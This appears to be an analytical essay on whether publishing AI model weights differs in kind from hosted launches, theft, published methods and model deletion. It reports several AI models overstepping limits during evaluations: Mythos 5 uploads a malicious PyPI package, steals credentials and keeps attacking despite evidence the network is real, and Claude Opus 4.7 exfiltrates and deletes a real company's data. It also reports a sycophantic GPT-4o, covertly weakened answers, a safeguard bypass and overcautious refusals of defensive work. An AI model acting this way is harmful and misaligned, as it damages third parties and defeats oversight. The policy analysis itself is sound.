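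The order of events is less clear than the framework suggests. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.AI offered broader access. But ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported on 15 August that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could already use it. Partners may have tested the model before the announcement, or subscribers may have received a version without the most sensitive functions. Either way, paying customers could use some version of the model before the two weeks of checks ended.

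Early access for subscribers is not necessarily a fault. Like the hosted launch in the example, it brought benefits immediately and could still be stopped. But the option was valuable only if Z.AI was prepared to use it, and the company had announced an approximate publication date before the assessments were finished. A bad result would have forced it to break a public promise. A developer that wanted to protect the option could announce the conditions for publication without giving a date.

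The weights came out roughly on schedule, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The licence requires some large companies that sell access to the model to undergo a safety review by Z.AI. But Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the published model.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. Z.AI's "trusted access" programme could do the same for its own service, but once the weights were public, an unverified user could download the model and try to restore whatever functions the service withheld.

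Two weeks still gives security partners time to look for flaws in important software and repair some of them before attackers have the same tool, and a short delay inconveniences users little if they can reach the model online. But it is a short time to test altered versions thoroughly. Z.AI's documentation and its model card on Hugging Face, also called *GLM-5.3*, give many scores for coding and cyber ability, but neither gives results from the safety assessments or from tests on versions with the refusals removed.

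A later copy of GLM-5.3's model card shows 410,074 downloads in the previous month, along with 37 compressed and 3 fine-tuned versions. If testers had found in August that the model could turn public fixes to Firefox into working attacks, as Epoch AI reported in October, Z.AI could have kept the weights private until Mozilla delivered its fixes faster.

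## Is open release different in kind from other decisions about AI?

Open release is different in kind from launching a hosted model, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model but nobody can withdraw published weights. Z.AI, for example, could have postponed publishing GLM-5.3 for as long as it liked, but it could not take the weights back afterwards. AI developers also make other decisions that they cannot fully undo, such as describing their training methods in papers, deleting old models and letting AI agents act on computers connected to the internet. A published training method is just as impossible to take back as published weights, and hosted models have done damage that remained after their developers stopped them.

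### How to tell a difference in kind from one of degree

Two decisions differ in degree if one is harder to reverse than the other, and in kind if only one can be reversed at all. Reversing a decision here means ending what it started, such as the use of a model, not repairing the harm done in the meantime.

One test is whether anyone could reverse the decision. Showing that the developer can't reverse it isn't enough, because a court or a government may have powers the developer lacks. Another test is whether reversal gradually becomes harder or becomes impossible at a single step. It also matters whether the choice runs only one way, as Tse and colleagues say of publishing weights.

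| Decision or event | Could anyone reverse it? | When does reversal become impossible? | Does it run one way only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | No, once strangers have copies. | At one step, when someone untraceable keeps a copy. | Yes. |
| Hosted launch | Yes, the provider can end the service. | Never, but the cost rises as customers come to depend on the model. | No. The provider can switch the model off and on again. |
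| Theft of closed weights | Perhaps, if police find the thief before the files spread. | At one step, as with a release. | Yes. A thief can publish secret weights, but nobody can make them secret again. |
| Publication of a training method | No, once people have read it. | At one step, when readers outside the developer's control learn it. | Yes. |
| An agent's actions on outside systems | It depends on the action. | It varies. Deleted records are easy to restore with a backup and may be lost without one. | Often. An operator can delay an action that it could not undo. |
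| Deletion of a model | Only roughly, by training a similar model. | At one step, when the last copy disappears. | Yes. |

For published weights, the decisive step can come very early, as Meta found when it closed its LLaMA download link too late.

### Two withdrawals of hosted models

OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o within days in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

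Users did not have to do anything, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. But OpenAI also needed to have kept the previous version's weights. If it had deleted them, it could have switched off the bad update but could not have restored exactly the same model as before.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later a US government export-control order forced the company to withdraw it. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown the same day. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a narrow weakness. Withdrawing a model with that many users is disruptive, but Anthropic could do it within hours.

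The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company then trained a new filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed the next day that users worldwide had access again.

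Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic could therefore offer Fable 5 to the public, reserve Mythos 5 for vetted organisations and bring the two back on different dates. A developer that publishes weights cannot keep versions separate in this way, because users can remove the safeguards.

In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a company known for publishing its models' weights. Anthropic was defending its own product. But if the tests were sound, the order removed a model that was easy to withdraw, while other models still had the ability that had caused concern.

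### What remains after a withdrawal

Restoring the old GPT-4o did not undo decisions people had already made on the flattering version's advice. Someone who had quit a job with its encouragement would still have been unemployed when the old version returned. A hosted launch is reversible in that the company can stop the service, but some of its effects may last.

The clearest example is a test in which Mythos 5 attacked real companies without its weights being released. An outside firm had built an exercise where the model had to find a secret on a simulated network. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the firm and Anthropic had mistakenly left a connection open. Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions for programmers, which mentioned a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public site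 where programmers download most software written in the language Python.

The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security system removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code copied some of the company's login credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic discovered the incident only in late July, when it searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar case.

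Deleting every copy of Mythos 5 would not have repaired any of this damage. The security company would still have needed to find out what the model had reached and replace the stolen credentials. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, Hugging Face similarly had to revoke the affected credentials, rebuild the compromised machines and close the flaw that had let the agents in. Such repairs stop an intruder from returning but do not make copied data secret again.

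Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the model's fictional target. Anthropic later reported that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company may be able to restore the deleted records from a backup, but it cannot undo the download if someone keeps a copy of the data. So a single attack by one agent can include both easily reversible and permanent actions.

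Anthropic first described these incidents mainly as operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were still in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement about their beliefs. Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence that the internet was real, and in follow-up experiments with clearer evidence, it kept attacking until the proof was unambiguous. Better isolation would have prevented the attacks, but the model's behaviour was also at fault.

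The incidents weaken the idea that developers can always undo mistakes made with models they host. Hosting still differs from publication, because Anthropic could stop the activity that caused the incidents. It halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs, and has since introduced live monitoring that reliably catches this behaviour in its tests. If the weights had been public, the 15 systems would have needed the same repairs, and other people could also have kept running the model without monitoring.

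### Stolen weights

A developer whose closed weights are stolen may not know it, because the thief takes a copy and the original stays where it was. Until someone notices the theft, no one can begin to reverse it. SecurityWeek warns that advanced attackers could get in, copy the weights and leave without altering the file.

Dan Lahav, chief executive of the security company Irregular, co-wrote a report for the research organisation RAND on how to prevent such thefts. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack and defines five levels of security against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. A laboratory that can stop ordinary criminals may still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

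The effects of a theft depend on whether the thief publishes the weights. An intelligence agency would probably keep them to itself, since publishing them would give its rivals the same advantage. There might then be only a few copies, in places where the developer's government could in principle negotiate their destruction, although it could never be sure that none remained. Researchers and hospitals would gain nothing from such a theft. If the thief published the weights, the result would be as irreversible as an open release.

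### Published methods and deleted models

In 2017 Google researchers published the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Once people elsewhere had learned the idea, Google could no longer withdraw it. By every test in the table, publishing a method is therefore the same kind of decision as publishing weights.

Publishing a trained model leaves the recipient less to do than publishing a method. Someone who has read the transformer paper still needs training data, engineers and many processors to build a useful model, while someone who has downloaded a trained model only needs a computer that can run it. Publishing a method usually leaves defenders more time, and it leaves governments some influence over people who need to buy the processors.

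The difference between releasing weights and publishing research can become very small. In 2023 Stanford withheld Alpaca's weights but published its data and method, which let anyone who had LLaMA's weights build a close copy cheaply. A regulator would have misjudged that case by treating every release of weights as exceptional and every research paper as harmless.

Deleting a model creates the opposite problem, because people lose something they may later need. A developer with the original data and code could train a replacement, but would have to pay for the training again and would probably get a slightly different model. Small differences can matter to a scientist trying to repeat an experiment, or to an investigator trying to find out why a model misbehaved.

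Anthropic's investigation of the PyPI attack shows the value of keeping old weights. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from selected points in the attack, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. They could not have done this if Anthropic had deleted the model in July to reassure the public. When a hosted model proves dangerous, switching it off and storing the weights securely leaves more options than deleting them.

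Publishing a model's weights makes their permanent loss much less likely, because outsiders can keep a model that its developer no longer wants. But publication is irreversible once even one copy is out of reach, whereas a deleted model can be restored as long as a copy survives. Neither deleting every questionable model nor publishing everything keeps all choices open.

### The argument for a difference in kind

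The strongest reason to treat open release as different in kind is that the developer loses all control over a copy at once. The provider of a hosted model can give up one control and keep the others. For example, it can stop monitoring customers but still limit how many requests they make, or let them fine-tune the model but still close their accounts. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer cannot restore any of these controls over that copy without that person's cooperation.

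Publishing a model's weights also ends control for everyone who might have acted in the developer's place. If the model were only hosted, a regulator could order a reckless provider to stop, and whoever bought a bankrupt provider's servers could switch the model off.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign for the same reason. Casper and colleagues point out that people often modify and redistribute open models several times, sometimes in different countries. Any of them could add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If a company is later attacked, investigators may have to work out whether the fault lay with the original developer, someone who modified the model or the business that installed it.

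The GPT-4o update also shows why being able to correct mistakes matters even to a careful developer. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the good results. OpenAI later concluded, "Our evals won't catch everything." Better tests reduce the number of mistakes, but a developer also needs a way to correct those that get through.

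Most people who had downloaded a model that flattered its users would probably have been glad to replace it with a better one. Losing control of the weights matters much more when the person who holds them benefits from the flaw.

This argument establishes a difference in kind between open release and a hosted launch, but it does not show that open release is worse.

### The argument for a difference of degree

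Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database software Redis, thinks people worry too much about the decision to publish. On his blog, where he writes as antirez, he calls open-weight models the mildest of AI's risks, although he believes AI could become dangerous enough to threaten human survival. He argues that the real risk is leaks rather than releases, because closed models are only a few terabytes of data and one person with access and bad intentions could leak them.

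Both LLaMA and Mistral's "miqu" model reached the public through people outside the laboratories that trained them. A company that shares its weights with partners has to trust those partners as well as its own staff. Someone who can carry a disk out of the building can easily take several terabytes. Copying over the internet is easier to stop. If a laboratory limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy 2 terabytes, which gives security staff time to notice.

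How far Sanfilippo's argument goes depends on how likely a leak is. If the chance is the same every year, then

chance of a leak within five years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^5

If closed weights have a 2% chance of becoming public each year, the chance over five years is about 10%, so a decision not to publish would very likely keep them private for that period. If the yearly chance is 20%, the five-year chance is about 67%, and the decision would often only delay publication. Sanfilippo doesn't estimate the yearly chance. The review by Bengio and colleagues reports no documented thefts, which suggests that it is low, but some thefts may have gone undetected.

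Sanfilippo also argues that developers publish open models only after testing them, and after similar models have been available online for some time. He is often right about the timing, but the testing is less reassuring because developers so rarely publish worst-case results. His argument also depends on the difference it is meant to reduce, since a leak is so serious because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. He gives developers good reason to guard closed weights better, but he does not show that publishing weights is reversible.

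He also expects the first serious AI accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff or outside partners are testing a new model. This warning has more recent evidence behind it. The PyPI attack and the break-in at Hugging Face both came from tests of closed models, although he considered the Hugging Face incident minor. A policy focused only on open release would have missed both. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework for open models because they found no substantial evidence that publishing a model makes this risk worse than it is for closed models.

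Some of a hosted model's abilities can also spread without anyone taking its weights. Customers keep the answers they receive, and a competitor can train its own model on them, a form of distillation. Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website in July 2026 that industrial-scale distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. His company sells such answers, so it has a commercial interest in stopping the practice.

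If a competitor publishes a model made this way, shutting down the original service does not affect the imitation. A hosted launch therefore has one consequence that may be as hard to reverse as an open release. But imitation takes time and money, and a provider that notices suspicious accounts can close them. The imitation also learns mostly from answers that the provider allowed. If filters blocked every request for help with a biological weapon, the competitor would have no such help from the original model to train on. Amodei says that distillation does not let China match or overtake the leading American models.

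Open weights are also less accessible in practice than the word "open" suggests. According to Solaiman and colleagues, in early 2025 customers paid $16 per million output tokens to use a hosted copy of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and $15 to use Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For someone without the hardware to run Llama, it was no cheaper than Claude, and both came through a company that could refuse service. DeepSeek's open V3 cost $1.10, so the price difference between the two open models was much larger than the difference between Llama and Claude.

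Solaiman and colleagues add that a simple interface can matter as much as the weights. It lets people with little technical skill, including those who want to cause harm, use a model. A closed model in a free app may therefore reach far more people than an open one that requires expensive hardware. Anyone estimating the harm from either model has to consider price and ease of use as well as whether the weights are public.

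Leaks, imitation and cost all affect how much danger a release adds, and for a particular model they may make the difference between publishing and hosting very small. There is therefore a strong case that, in terms of risk, open release differs from other decisions about AI only in degree. That case does not extend to reversibility, because none of these factors lets the publisher withdraw the weights.

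### Access that no one can cut off

Some people value open weights because nobody can withdraw them. The suspension of Fable 5 led Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who once led the research team Google Brain, to write *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* in June 2026. He said that many businesses and governments were now working faster to secure "access to AI that no one else can terminate" (Ng, 2026). A company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost the model overnight because of a dispute it had no part in, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running.

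Ng also objected to how Anthropic had used its power over customers. Fable 5's terms restricted people from using it to build competing language models. At first, he wrote, Anthropic secretly gave weaker answers to users it detected doing research on language models. After protests, it began to tell them but kept the restriction. People who run their own copy of a model can be sure it will not change unless they change it.

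Ng expects countries that fear losing access to American AI to invest in alternatives, including open models, although he accepts that training a leading model is difficult. Governments have reacted this way to other threats to their supplies. China sped up its efforts to make its own computer chips after the United States restricted exports, and the United States looked harder for other sources of rare-earth minerals after China threatened to withhold them. The fear of losing access is not limited to one company's models, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

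Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, argues that Anthropic made the same case for itself in June, when Washington switched off its model, and then declined to defend open weights in July. The comparison is only partly fair. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It was objecting to how the government had used its power, whereas open weights remove that power, whether the government would have used it well or badly.

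The drawback is that bad actors can rely on published weights as confidently as a hospital can, and nobody can take the weights away from only the bad actors. This supports Amodei's call for mandatory tests before release, when publication can still be refused.

Owning a copy also brings less independence than Ng's argument may suggest. A hospital that runs a small model on its own server is well protected if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government orders a stop to exports, but a start-up that rents processors to run a very large model still depends on its cloud company. The files stay as they are, so users who want a better model next year depend on some developer being willing to publish one.

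A fallback model can be reliable without being the most powerful one available. A clinic that uses a hosted model to summarise medical notes could keep an older open model ready in case the service disappears. The older model might make more mistakes, but the clinic could keep working. Users like this can benefit from the permanence of open weights even if developers do not publish every new model with dangerous abilities.

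Security teams have a better claim to recent open models, because an older one may be too weak to defend against attackers with new tools. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, several security researchers had complained that Anthropic's safeguards blocked legitimate defensive work even before hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in. As a compromise, several independent companies in different countries could host the same restricted model for verified defenders. No single company or government could then cut everyone off, but the hosts could still withdraw the model together if it proved too dangerous. Each additional host would also be another place the weights could leak from.
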